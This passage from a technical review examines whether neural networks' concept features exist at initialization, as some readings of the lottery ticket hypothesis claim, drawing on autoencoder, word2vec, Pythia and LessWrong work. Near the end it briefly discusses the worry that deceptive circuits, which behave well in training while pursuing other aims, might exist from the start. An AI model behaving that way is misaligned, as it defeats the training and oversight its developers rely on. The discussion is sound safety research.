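| 2,154 | 11% | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 0.88 |

The 10% of atoms with the highest purity at step 1,000 had an average final purity of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the lowest 10%. The correlation at that step ranged from 0.26 to 0.41 across the dictionary sizes Yang tried, from 256 to 8,192 atoms. It also held separately for atoms that respond to rare tokens and those that respond to common ones, so it doesn't come only from atoms that respond to a frequent word such as "the".

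The paper's abstract describes the top tenth as more than twelve times purer than the baseline, which greatly overstates the effect. That baseline is 1/15, because there are 15 parts of speech. But purity always counts the most common label, and 21 percent of the tokens are nouns, so 100 tokens drawn at random have a purity of about 0.22, as Yang's appendix explains. The right comparison for a prediction is the average final purity of all active atoms, because most atoms become fairly pure whatever their early rank. That average was 0.58 in the one run for which Yang reports it, so the atoms ranked highest early on become about 1.4 times as pure as average. The early ranking predicts only how pure an atom will be, not whether it will respond to nouns or verbs.

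### Nothing to see at the start

Yang connects the rise in the correlation to a sudden transition. The theory imagines a set of cluster centres that all sit at the average of the data. Let β be the precision of the clusters, which is high when they are narrow. If the clusters are wider than the data, one of them describes everything and the centres have no reason to separate. Staying together becomes unstable when β passes

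β_c = 1/λ_max

where λ_max is the variance of the data in the direction where it varies most. If that variance is 4, the centres begin to split at β = 0.25. In the autoencoder, Yang placed the transition at step 261, where a measure of how loosely tokens of the same class cluster together reached its peak.

Before the transition, an atom's purity barely predicted its final purity, and the atoms' activation patterns were no more similar to the final ones than random patterns would be. This is evidence against a lottery in which the winning atoms are already recognizable at initialization. If some atoms had started as rough noun or verb detectors that training merely sharpened, the early ranking should have had some predictive value at step 46.

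The result doesn't rule out a subtler precursor, because purity may be too crude to detect a slight bias towards nouns in an otherwise random atom. Similarly, the neuron with an overlap of 0.12 looked nearly useless as a dog detector. In Yang's theory, random differences at initialization help determine which way each centre moves once the split begins. One test would be to train several autoencoders from the same starting weights on differently ordered data, as Ding and colleagues did with their embeddings, and check whether the same atoms end up pure.

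Yang also found that such precursors can appear by mistake. One way to follow atoms through training is to pair each early atom with the final atom whose activations are most similar. This method gave a correlation of about 0.30 as early as step 46. But purity is calculated from the same activations, so pairing similar atoms automatically pairs those with similar purity. The figures in the table avoid this by comparing each atom only with itself.

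### Why the analogy is weak

Yang calls the comparison with lottery tickets a "weak analogy" for two reasons. The promising atoms can be recognized only after the transition, not at initialization. They also reach their final purity by training alongside all the other atoms, whereas a winning ticket trains alone. The similarity is that early events have lasting effects in both cases.

The first contrast needs a correction. Yang writes that winning tickets are identifiable at initialization, but Frankle and Carbin had to train the dense network first to find theirs. Yang's winning atoms can be identified earlier, after 5 percent of a training run. But Yang's account does not require showing that these early leaders could succeed without the other atoms, and that kind of independence is central to the original hypothesis.

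A larger problem with applying the result to concepts is that it concerns the autoencoder's training, not the language model's. Pythia had learned to distinguish nouns from verbs before the autoencoder's first step. The autoencoder's training determined which atom would pick up a pattern that was present in the activations throughout. Atom 700 became a noun detector at step 1,000 of the autoencoder's training, but this doesn't show when or why Pythia came to represent nouns.

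To study that history, researchers need activations saved while the language model was training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses such activations from three models of about a billion weights each, Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM. It trains crosscoders, a variant of sparse autoencoders that learns one shared dictionary for several checkpoints, here with 16,384 features, so that researchers can follow a feature from one checkpoint to the next. The method is least certain near the start of training, when the effects of a lottery at initialization would have to appear. The paper notes that activations from very early checkpoints are often hard to reconstruct from a few active features, although its own crosscoders still worked when they included such checkpoints.

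## How far the training data fixes the features

The main alternative to explaining concept features by a network's starting weights is that they come from regularities in the training data. In English text, for example, "puppy" occurs near "dog" far more often than expected by chance. A network that predicts text can lower its loss by learning this pattern, whatever its random starting weights. If such regularities determine the features, networks with different seeds should learn the same ones.

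Researchers have worked out this idea most fully for word2vec, a method from 2013 that gives each word an embedding of a few hundred numbers. Word2vec has no deep stack of layers, so everything it learns is in the embeddings.

### From word counts to patterns

Word2vec's training program takes pairs of words that occur close together in text and raises the dot product of their embeddings. It also takes pairs of words at random and lowers theirs. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, simplified the loss until they could solve it. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, Pᵢⱼ the share of nearby pairs made up of words i and j, and x the dot product wᵢ·wⱼ of their embeddings. In the simplified loss, each pair of words contributes

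Pᵢⱼ(x²/4 − x) + PᵢPⱼ(x²/4 + x)

The first term comes from real pairs and favours a high x, while the second comes from random pairs and favours a low one. The sum is smallest when

x = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Call this value Mᵢⱼ. It is zero if the two words occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, positive if they do so more often, and negative if less often. Karkada and colleagues also weighted the pairs so that common words don't dominate, much as word2vec does by skipping many occurrences of words like "the". Apart from constants, the loss is then

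Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ − Mᵢⱼ)²

Training therefore fits embeddings so that their dot products approximate the table M. In matrix form this is WWᵀ ≈ M, where each row of W is one word's embedding. This problem is called matrix factorization. Karkada and colleagues built on Levy and Goldberg's 2014 result that word2vec implicitly factorizes a closely related table.

With 10,000 words and 200 numbers per word, the embeddings can't reproduce M exactly. At best, they capture its 200 strongest patterns. Each pattern is an eigenvector of M, with one number for every word, and its eigenvalue λ measures how much of M it accounts for.

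Random starting weights contain a little of every pattern. If they are small, the strength a of each pattern in WWᵀ approximately follows

da/dt = a(λ − a)

It grows exponentially at the rate λ and levels off when it reaches λ. It gets halfway at about

t = (1/λ) ln(λ/a₀)

where a₀ is its strength at the start. The counts determine λ. The random draw affects only a₀, and the logarithm greatly reduces the effect of a₀ on the timing. Strong patterns therefore tend to emerge first, one after another.

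### A language of four words

Suppose a language has only the words "dog", "puppy", "cat" and "kitten", all equally common. A text contains 1,600 pairs of nearby words, so if the words were paired at random, we would expect 100 pairs in each cell of this table.

| | dog | puppy | cat | kitten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 180 | 120 | 60 | 40 |
| puppy | 120 | 180 | 40 | 60 |
| cat | 60 | 40 | 180 | 120 |
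| kitten | 40 | 60 | 120 | 180 |

For "dog" and "puppy", M is (120 − 100)/110, or 0.18. It is 0.57 for a word with itself, −0.50 for "dog" and "cat", and −0.86 for "dog" and "kitten". The table M has three patterns with positive eigenvalues. The last column shows when each pattern, starting at a strength of 0.0001, reaches half its final strength.

| Pattern | dog | puppy | cat | kitten | λ | Halfway at |
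|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | + | + | − | − | 2.11 | 4.7 |
| Age | + | − | + | − | 0.75 | 11.9 |
| Remainder | + | − | − | + | 0.03 | 178 |

The fourth pattern, with the same sign for every word, has a negative eigenvalue. WWᵀ can't represent it, so it dies away.

An embedding of two numbers can encode both species and age. One solution places "dog" at (0.73, 0.43), "puppy" at (0.73, −0.43), "cat" at (−0.73, 0.43) and "kitten" at (−0.73, −0.43). The step from "puppy" to "dog" is the same as the step from "kitten" to "cat", which is why such embeddings can complete analogies.

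Suppose the random initialization happens to make the age pattern ten times stronger at the start. It then reaches half its final strength at time 8.9 instead of 11.9, still well after the species pattern. It would have to start about 220 times stronger to reach that point at the same time as species, and even then training would end with the same two patterns at the same strengths. In modular addition, by contrast, a lead of less than a fifth could affect the outcome, because the frequencies were equally useful and the leading frequency's growth kept accelerating.

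The random starting weights also determine how the solution is rotated. Turning all four embeddings through the same angle leaves their dot products unchanged, so every rotated version has the same loss. One seed might put species entirely in the first coordinate, while another might split it equally between the two. If the coordinates were neurons, the starting weights would determine which neurons carry the concept but not whether the network has it.

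The random start matters more when two patterns are equally strong in the data. Suppose "dog" occurred 90 times with "puppy" and 90 times with "cat", with the rest of the table changed to match. Species and age would then both have λ = 1.43. If each word's embedding is a single number, it has room for only one pattern, and any mixture of the two fits equally well. A start with equal amounts of both leads to a feature that separates "dog" from "kitten" and gives "puppy" and "cat" zero. A different start might lead to a feature that is mostly species or mostly age.

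### Patterns in Wikipedia

Karkada and colleagues trained word2vec and their simplified version of it on two billion words of Wikipedia. In both, the words nearest the strongest pattern were people's names, which they took to represent biography. The next two concerned government and geography, and a somewhat weaker one concerned warfare. By the hundredth pattern, the nearest words no longer suggested any topic.

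On a standard set of analogies, word2vec got 68.0 percent right and the simplified version got 65.1 percent. Embeddings computed directly from M, without random starting weights or gradient descent, got 66.3 percent. These features don't require a lucky draw of starting weights, since a calculation without any draw produces nearly the same embeddings.

A concept can combine several patterns. Karkada and colleagues subtracted one word's embedding from the other's in pairs such as "went" and "going". The differences shared a direction, made up mainly of a few strong patterns, many related to history or change over time. So even the past tense can emerge from word counts, as a combination of broader patterns.

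The theory covers only very simple models, and the derivation of its result for random starting weights has some unproved steps. It also assumes tiny starting weights, although the learning curves matched it reasonably well when word2vec used its usual, larger ones. The neat order in which patterns appear depends on how word pairs are weighted, and in ordinary word2vec the patterns mix slightly as they grow. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies a similar analysis to a simplified next-word model. With a suitably weighted loss, that model learns all its patterns at the same time, so the loss can change the order in which patterns appear even when the text stays the same.

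### The months in a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, compared the theory with larger language models. They first observed that how often two months occur together depends mainly on the interval between them. The patterns in a table of these co-occurrences are waves around the year, which come in pairs of a cosine and a sine with equal eigenvalues. Each pair places the months on a circle, like the circles in modular addition.

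Here, however, the data favour one circle over the others. Suppose the entries of M shrink by a factor of 2.7 for every six months separating the two months being compared. The eigenvalue for the circle that the months go round once a year is then about 7.5 times that for the circle they go round twice. Because the favoured circle's two eigenvalues are equal, only its orientation is left to chance, such as whether January is at the top or the bottom.

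The predicted circle appeared in word embeddings and in the activations of a large language model. Karkada and colleagues found similar agreement for historical years, which lie along a curve, and for American states, whose arrangement partly matches their geography.

They then deleted every entry that paired two months from a table based on Wikipedia and computed embeddings from what remained. The months still formed a circle in the right order (the researchers left out May, which has other meanings). Words such as "ski" and "beach" also vary with the seasons, so "December" and "August" still appear near different words. Adding strongly seasonal words to the months restored the circle, but adding number words did not.

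A feature might survive differences between training runs because hundreds of words carry the same regularity, so no single pair of words or lucky weight is essential. For large language models, though, the only evidence is that the observed shapes match the predicted ones. The deletion experiment changed the word counts behind simple embeddings, and the researchers didn't retrain a large model on altered text.

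### Training the same language model again

A more direct test is to train one language model repeatedly with different seeds. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares how 50 such reruns of Pythia, ten at each of five sizes, distribute attention over the same texts. After a correction for position in the text, each rerun's agreement with the average of the other nine was 0.78 for the smallest models, which have 14 million weights. It was 0.95 at 160 million and 0.94 at 410 million.

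Some of this agreement may have little to do with concepts. In a wider comparison of models that share Pythia's tokenizer, agreement was 0.83 on real text, 0.72 when the words were shuffled and 0.60 on random tokens. The drop suggests that meaningful text accounts for part of the agreement, although the scrambled texts also differed in length. The agreement on random tokens must come from something else, perhaps the frequencies of individual tokens or the models' shared design.

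Behaviour can be equally consistent across random seeds. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tests three copies of a language model, each trained from a different seed, on many grammatical constructions. On a learning scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the best and worst copy averaged 0.06. But neither grammar scores nor attention patterns show whether the models have the same features.

### Two autoencoders on one model

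The best-known evidence against recurring features comes from sparse autoencoders. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on activations from the sixth layer of Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order, and they differed only in the seed for their initial weights.

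The features have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them with an algorithm that maximizes their total similarity. Each feature has one direction that detects it in the activations and another that adds it back when the autoencoder reconstructs them. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if both directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42 percent of features were shared. With nine autoencoders, about 35 percent of the features still appeared in just one.

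For Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 features each shared 30 percent of their features. Larger autoencoders generally shared a smaller portion, and longer training increased the overlap. An older type of autoencoder was more consistent than the current type. Many unshared features were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other autoencoder was unrelated.

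Both autoencoders were applied to the same trained Pythia, so their disagreement comes entirely from the autoencoders. The 42 percent is therefore not evidence that luck determines a language model's features.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* attributes much of this disagreement to a choice of axes. The researchers trained 96 autoencoders on the seventh layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature from one autoencoder had a match in about 75 percent of the others. Many features recurred in nearly all of the autoencoders, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

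The features that almost never recurred still tended to lie in the same region of the activation space. If one autoencoder describes a three-dimensional region with three directions at right angles, and another includes the diagonal between them, the diagonal has a cosine of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with each of the three. That is below the 0.7 needed for a match, so the diagonal counts as unmatched even though it lies in the same region. A classifier that identified the unstable directions of one autoencoder worked about as well on another, which also suggests that their location isn't arbitrary.

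The unstable features also contributed less to GPT-2's predictions. Replacing GPT-2's activations with a reconstruction that lacked many unstable features raised its prediction error only modestly, while leaving out far fewer stable ones raised it much more. The unstable features were active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for the stable ones. Their descriptions often mentioned fragments of words, while those of stable features more often mentioned phrases.

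To find out whether different *models* have different features, researchers would need to train the language model from several seeds and train several autoencoders on each resulting model. Only disagreement between models beyond that between autoencoders on the same model would count as a difference between the models. Researchers also couldn't compare the feature directions directly, because each model may have its neurons in a different order or its activations rotated. They could instead compare which passages activate each feature, or compare the distances between words, which rotation doesn't change. The comparison of the months used distances.

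### Features that form during pretraining

Repeated training tests whether features recur, but not when they form. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia, from the random weights at step 0 to the end of training at step 143,000. A crosscoder gives each feature a separate direction at every checkpoint, and the length of that direction indicates how strong the feature is at that checkpoint. To check this, the researchers trained linear probes to detect when features were active, and the probes made fewer errors where the lengths were greater (a correlation of −0.87).

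Most features in the middle layers followed one of two patterns. Some were present in the random network, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then gradually faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various times after that. Most of these later features lasted for more than 60 percent of the checkpoints.

The features present at step 0 may be weak support for the pre-existence claim, since Heap and colleagues had already found readable directions for individual words in random transformers. In Pythia-160M, most features in the two earliest layers were present from initialization, which Ge and colleagues relate to the tendency of early layers to represent single tokens. The features from initialization tended to fade in the middle layers, where broader concepts seem more likely to be found.

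The directions also changed, and for features that formed later, the directions before and after step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular. This is partly expected, because a feature that hardly exists yet has no meaningful direction, and two random directions in 768 dimensions are almost perpendicular. However, the crosscoder started with the same direction for each feature at every checkpoint, which should have made the directions more alike. The result is evidence against the idea that concept detectors exist at initialization and merely get stronger, though an average could hide slight precursors.

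Ge and colleagues also tested whether Pythia used these features. One task was to choose the right verb after a phrase such as "The teachers near the desk". Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark the end of the phrase between noun and verb. Removing a few tens of features disrupted performance on this and two other tasks.

Models seem to learn word statistics before they form most of these features. Early in training, Pythia's predictions came to match the frequencies of single words and adjacent pairs. The features that Ge and colleagues call emergent formed afterwards, and more complex ones tended to peak later, although the correlation was only 0.31. *Crosscoding Through Time* describes a similar progression, from early features that detect word fragments such as "-ists" to later ones that respond to whole groups of words, such as nouns formed from verbs.

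The order in which a network learns features depends on its training task as well as the text. Saphra and Lopez found in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (2018) that a language model learned parts of speech before topics. The strongest patterns in the Wikipedia embeddings, by contrast, were topics. The training tasks probably explain the difference. The embeddings were trained on words up to 32 places apart, which often share a topic, whereas the language model had to predict the next word, and parts of speech help a great deal with that.

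### How strongly the data prefer a feature

If the same concepts form whatever the random seed, the seed can't explain why those concepts form. It could still explain which neurons carry them, as in the rotated embeddings. The word2vec theory supports this argument well for simple models. The evidence for large models is less direct. Ge and colleagues followed only one run of each model, so they couldn't tell whether another seed would have produced the same emergent features.

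Even in the simple theory, the data favour some features much more strongly than others. Leaving a pattern out adds λ² to the summed squared error. In the original table of four words, this adds 4.45 for species, 0.56 for age and 0.001 for the remainder. If a model has room for only 200 patterns, and the 200th and 201st are almost equally strong, the error is almost the same whichever of the two it learns.

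Deep networks have many more ways to use the same regularity, so they may have more near-ties than word2vec. Researchers could look for them in the 50 Pythia reruns by listing the concept features in each rerun, allowing for the inconsistency of their autoencoders, and measuring how much the loss rises when they remove each feature. If the data fix the important features and leave the rest to chance, removing the concepts that are missing from some reruns should mostly raise the loss only slightly.

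## How interpretability writing has used the hypothesis

Few of the experiments so far support the idea that concept detectors already exist in random weights. Yet versions of that idea became a common summary of the lottery ticket hypothesis, partly because of how Frankle and Carbin first worded it.

### Three wordings of one hypothesis

In an early version of the paper, from April 2018, the hypothesis was a claim about why ordinary training works, namely that it succeeds if one of the network's subnetworks has had a "lucky random initialization".

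In another 2018 version, subtitled *Finding Small, Trainable Neural Networks*, Frankle and Carbin are more careful. They state only that a large network that trains successfully contains a subnetwork that can match it when trained alone. They add an untested conjecture that large networks train more easily because they offer more combinations from which training can recover a winning ticket. But in the abstract they still introduce the hypothesis as a way "to explain why it is easier to train large networks", and describe winning tickets as having "won the initialization lottery". By 2019, they explained ordinary training only through the conjecture.

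The lottery language also suggested more about the starting weights than the experiments had found. In the *Finding Small* version, moving a ticket's connections to random places did slightly more damage than redrawing its starting weights, and Frankle and Carbin concluded that structure seemed more important than initialization. The starting weights of their MNIST tickets were mostly large positive and large negative values, a pattern that does not show what any neuron detects. Weights that began near zero usually stayed small and got pruned.

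By the time he wrote his thesis, Frankle had dropped lucky initialization from the main claim. He claims that the subnetworks exist "from an early point in training", and he finds them "retroactively" by pruning a trained network and rewinding the remaining weights to their values at that point.

### A summary that merges the claims

Many people who work on AI safety and interpretability post on LessWrong, a forum whose wiki has an entry on the hypothesis. According to the entry, networks "get most of their performance" from subnetworks "already present at initialization" that "approximate the final policy", meaning the trained network's behaviour. In the entry's account, training then gives more weight to the winning subnetwork and less to the rest. The entry credits this hypothesis to Frankle and Carbin.

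The phrase "already present at initialization" is true of every subnetwork, because a subnetwork is a mask applied to the starting weights. Approximating the final policy is a much stronger condition. It means the ticket more or less works before training, which is close to the strong lottery ticket hypothesis and is not what Frankle and Carbin proposed. The sentence about training states the selection claim. The entry's definition never mentions training the subnetwork alone, so it omits the trainability claim, the only one of these that Frankle and Carbin tested.

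Describing training as shifting influence among subnetworks is also misleading, because it suggests that each subnetwork can be strengthened or weakened independently. In a toy network with 100 weights, each weight belongs to 2⁹⁹ subnetworks, half of the total, so a gradient step that raises one weight changes all of those subnetworks at once.

Wentworth's *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021) includes a similar summary by the LessWrong contributor Daniel Kokotajlo, in which some subnetwork is "already decent at the task" and training reinforces it while dampening the others. *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a later post reviewing the debate, reports that Kokotajlo and Daniel Filan discussed this summary and seem to agree that the original experiments don't imply it.

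### The argument over dog detectors

Wentworth liked the simple picture but doubted its strongest form, in which a network at initialization already contains circuits for recognizing dogs: "Modern neural networks are big, but not that big." In the comments, he explained that by such a circuit he meant a neuron that already activates for dogs. There are far too many possible functions for a network to have a neuron for most of them. Even for images of ten black-or-white pixels, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ (about 10³⁰⁸) ways to sort the images into two groups. But he thought it plausible that some random neurons compute simpler functions, such as detecting edges.

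Counting the possible functions can't settle the question alone because, as Wentworth acknowledged, a dog detector isn't a typical function. Detectors for some simple categories are more common in random networks than the count would lead us to expect. For example, some units in a random AlexNet responded selectively to faces.

One reply objected that papers had shown "exactly this", citing Zhou and colleagues' supermasks. Another cited proofs that a random network needs to be only modestly larger than a target network to contain it. Wentworth answered that these results involve pruning. Until someone deletes the other connections, the neurons in the hidden circuit don't respond to dogs, so there is no particular reason why gradient descent would strengthen them as dog detectors.

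A thought experiment in the same discussion makes the point without any randomness. Every pair of neurons is connected by a set of weights, each half the size of the last (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on). Keeping only 1/2 and 1/8 gives a connection of 0.625, and other choices give other values, so a mask can produce almost any circuit with that number of neurons. Since every pair started with identical connections, there was no lucky draw, and it would be odd to say the original network had anything useful in it.

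Other replies questioned why the feature had to be a single neuron. They argued that if some weighted sum of neurons tracked dogs at initialization, gradient descent could find it easily. This objection is fair, and it fits the definition of a concept feature as a neuron or a direction. But with enough neurons, some weighted sum will fit almost any set of labels, so the sum has to work on new pictures, and its success must not come from fitting it to thousands of labelled ones.

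Another participant thought Wentworth was overstating how wrong the naive picture is. Each random connection belongs to many circuits, some helpful and some harmful, and the gradient roughly measures the connection's net contribution, so training could favour circuits that start out slightly useful. This is a reasonable defence of the precursor claim, but it doesn't show that networks start with finished detectors, since a circuit can be slightly useful without being one.

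### Tickets made of small weight changes

Wentworth's own proposal keeps the idea of selection and gives up subnetworks. If the weights move by a small amount Δθ, a linear approximation gives the network's new output:

f(x; θ₀ + Δθ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + Σᵢ Δθᵢ gᵢ(x)

Here gᵢ(x) is the derivative of the output with respect to weight i, measured at the starting weights. It shows how strongly a small change in that weight would affect the output on input x. Every choice of Δθ gives a different function of x. These functions make up what he calls the parameter tangent space, and each one is a ticket.

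The random weights θ₀ fix all the gᵢ and so determine the set of tickets. Each training example gives one equation that Δθ must satisfy. A network with a million weights and 50,000 examples has many more unknowns than equations, so many tickets typically fit the data perfectly. Drawing on work by Mingard and others, Wentworth suggests that SGD in effect picks one of these tickets at random.

All this depends on the weights moving very little, which he thinks is true of large networks. A single neuron illustrates what is lost when they move further. Suppose its response to a dog picture and its outgoing weight both start at 0.1, so it adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the "dog" score.

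| Change in both the response and the outgoing weight | Actual contribution | Linear approximation |
|---|---|---|
| +0.01 | 0.0121 | 0.0120 |
| +1 | 1.21 | 0.21 |

The approximation includes the new outgoing weight applied to the old response and the old outgoing weight applied to the new response. It omits the product of the two changes, which captures the network's use of what the neuron has newly learned to detect. When a neuron becomes a dog detector and later layers come to rely on it, that product is most of the effect.

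According to one reply to Wentworth, such models can't explain feature learning, because training only finds coefficients for a fixed set of random functions and doesn't change what individual neurons compute. Wentworth's complaint about pruning also applies here, because Δθ has one adjustable number per weight, chosen to fit the data, and so can hold at least as much information as a mask. The existence of a Δθ that produces a function therefore doesn't show that the network computed that function at the start.

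Vanessa Kosoy proposed testing this directly by finding the best point in the tangent space of a random network and comparing it with the result of ordinary training. A reply said researchers had done much the same for infinitely wide networks, and that the linear versions did worse, "but not by a lot", mostly on fairly easy tasks. Comments on a later post, *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, are more sceptical. One expresses doubt that the approximation holds for recent language models, and another cites evidence that it does substantially worse even for plain fully connected networks. In Pythia, many middle-layer features began to form only around training step 1,000, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that neurons keep their original responses.

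The tangent-space version is of little help with concept features because the approximation is accurate only when the network's internal features hardly change, so it leaves out how new ones form. It may still help explain why large networks generalize well. Wentworth was cautious about this version and wrote that he wouldn't bet against someone likely to understand the subject.

### The hypothesis and the conjecture in later posts

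*Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* quotes Frankle and Carbin's hypothesis and conjecture separately, then calls the conjecture the "hypothesis", which it describes as the convention. The name is confusing, but the post explains the ideas carefully. A winning ticket has some poorly understood property that makes it easy to train, but it isn't already trained. Even if a subnetwork would do well alone, no neuron necessarily expresses that subnetwork's output, because each neuron combines the outputs of a vast number of overlapping subnetworks.

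According to the post, supermasks do make Kokotajlo's summary roughly accurate if "decent" can mean worse than linear regression. Its example is a supermask with 20 percent error on MNIST, compared with 12 percent for a linear classifier. Zhou and colleagues' learned masks were far more accurate, but much of that accuracy came from training on the labels, so they don't support the summary either.

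*Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* distinguishes the hypothesis from the conjecture throughout, and concludes that the hypothesis is fairly uncontroversial while the conjecture remains unclear. It describes a test, suggested by Filan, that compares the tickets found by training and pruning with those found by a supermask search, which never trains the weights. The post argues that if the two methods found almost the same subnetwork, that would be strong evidence for the conjecture. The comparison would need a good baseline, because two random masks that each keep half the weights already agree on about half of all positions, and both methods might favour weights that start large.

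Both posts also describe work by Morcos and others, who found that a ticket from one dataset could train well on another. This counts against reading tickets as collections of ready-made concepts. A head start on recognizing lorries would help little on a dataset without lorries, so the ticket's advantage is probably something more general, such as edge detectors or a good division of weights among the layers.

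The wording mattered to these writers partly because they worried about safety. Abram Demski argued that some versions of the hypothesis "seem to imply that deceptive circuits are already present at the beginning of training". Such circuits would make an AI behave well in training while pursuing other aims. If training only selects among existing candidates, there is no early stage before such a circuit exists.

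In the tangent-space version of the hypothesis, a deceptive network is "present" only in the sense that some parameter change Δθ would produce it, just as other changes would produce honest or useless networks. The practical risk depends on how likely training is to arrive at the deceptive one, whether or not it is called "present".

### Circuits that need two parts

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) makes the most substantial use of the hypothesis to explain a circuit. One of its tasks is to predict a repeated stretch in a sequence of random tokens. Transformers solve it with two attention heads. One head passes each token's identity on to the token after it. The other, called an induction head, uses this to find what followed the current token the last time it appeared. Because the tokens are random, neither head reduces the loss without the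 other, which raises the question of why gradient descent builds either of them.

Nanda and Lieberum suggest that the random layers contain many partial circuits, and that "SGD will reinforce the relevant circuits and suppress the useless circuits". For example, a head that attends equally to the ten preceding tokens gives a tenth of its attention to the token just before. It is a poor substitute for a head that attends only to that token, but it is enough to make a rough induction head slightly useful. They predict that this is most of the explanation, but warn that the section "could easily be totally wrong".

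*Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* objects that this explanation depends on the untested conjecture, since the existence of a trainable subnetwork wouldn't be enough. The hypothesis alone is indeed not enough, but the explanation may need less than the conjecture. Suppose that the two heads have strengths a and b and that the benefit is their product ab. The gradient for a is then proportional to b, and the gradient for b is proportional to a. If both start at zero, neither grows. If random weights make both slightly positive, each helps the other grow, slowly at first and then faster. The waves in modular addition grow in much the same way. For the heads, this requires a weak initial version of each, but not a sparse subnetwork that could train alone.

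### Tickets in recent papers

Few interpretability papers from 2025 and 2026 seem to use lottery tickets to explain where features come from. The clearest exception is the study of logical formulas described earlier, *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026). They make a precursor claim that, in a toy setting, winning tickets correspond to places "already near, at initialization" to the final codes.

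Other work uses the idea without making claims about initial features. *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* takes tickets from a network that has begun to generalize, and finds that they greatly shorten the delay before generalization. These "grokked tickets" rely on a mask that training has already shaped. Gao and colleagues prune trained transformers to isolate circuits with recognizable concepts, but don't trace those concepts back to the starting weights. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) treats the hypothesis as a well-supported finding about trainable subnetworks that has mainly helped research on sparsity and training dynamics.

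The idea that features grow from precursors also appears in writing that doesn't invoke the lottery ticket hypothesis. *Deep Learning and Precipitation Reactions*, a LessWrong post, compares training to crystals growing from small seeds. The seeds correspond to "proto-features", weak and fragile detectors that appear at or soon after initialization. Training strengthens those that reduce the loss most. The post acknowledges some hand-waving, but its main claim is that the two processes go through the same stages because they follow the same kind of dynamics.

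The strongest recent wording comes from outside interpretability. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) says winning tickets suggest that useful sparse structure is "already latent in the dense initialisation", so that training resembles identifying an existing subnetwork. It limits this claim to settings where researchers have found tickets. Even there, the relearning experiments offer another explanation, which is that a pruned network can succeed by returning to a solution that dense training found first.

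### From a trainable subnetwork to an existing concept

To get from Frankle and Carbin's result to the conclusion that training picks out concepts already in the random weights, one needs five premises:

1. The random network contains a sparse subnetwork that trains well alone.
2. Ordinary training of the dense network works by finding and training that subnetwork.
3. The subnetwork already performs the task before training.
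4. It does so using the concept features that the trained network will have.
5. Those features are active in the dense network while all its other weights are still in place.

The table shows which claim each text makes and which of these premises it asserts or needs without adequate support.

| Text | Claim | Unsupported premise |
|---|---|---|
| Frankle and Carbin, April 2018 wording | Trainability and selection | 2 |
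| LessWrong's wiki entry | Selection of a ticket that already works | 2 and 3 |
| Reply to Wentworth citing supermasks | Pre-existence | 5 |
| Wentworth | Selection among small weight changes | None of the five (he rejects 5), but assumes that weights barely move |
| *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* | Selection | 2 |
| *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* | Trainability | None (leaves 2 open) |
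| Nanda and Lieberum | Selection, though precursors would do | 2, offered as speculation |
| Bebchuk and Shavit | Trainability and precursors | None (near-codes take the place of 4) |
| *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* | Trainability, with a mask from late in training | None |
| *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* | Trainability | None |
| *Deep Learning and Precipitation Reactions* | Precursors | None (makes no use of tickets) |
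| *The Mathematics of AI Winters* | Selection | 2 |

Most of the overreading therefore concerns how training works. The claim that dog-recognizing circuits exist at initialization appears only in the reply about supermasks, and it rests on treating a circuit that appears after deleting connections as one that was active before. Someone who knows the hypothesis only from the wiki entry could easily make the same mistake, because a subnetwork that "approximates the final policy" sounds like one that already has the final network's concepts.
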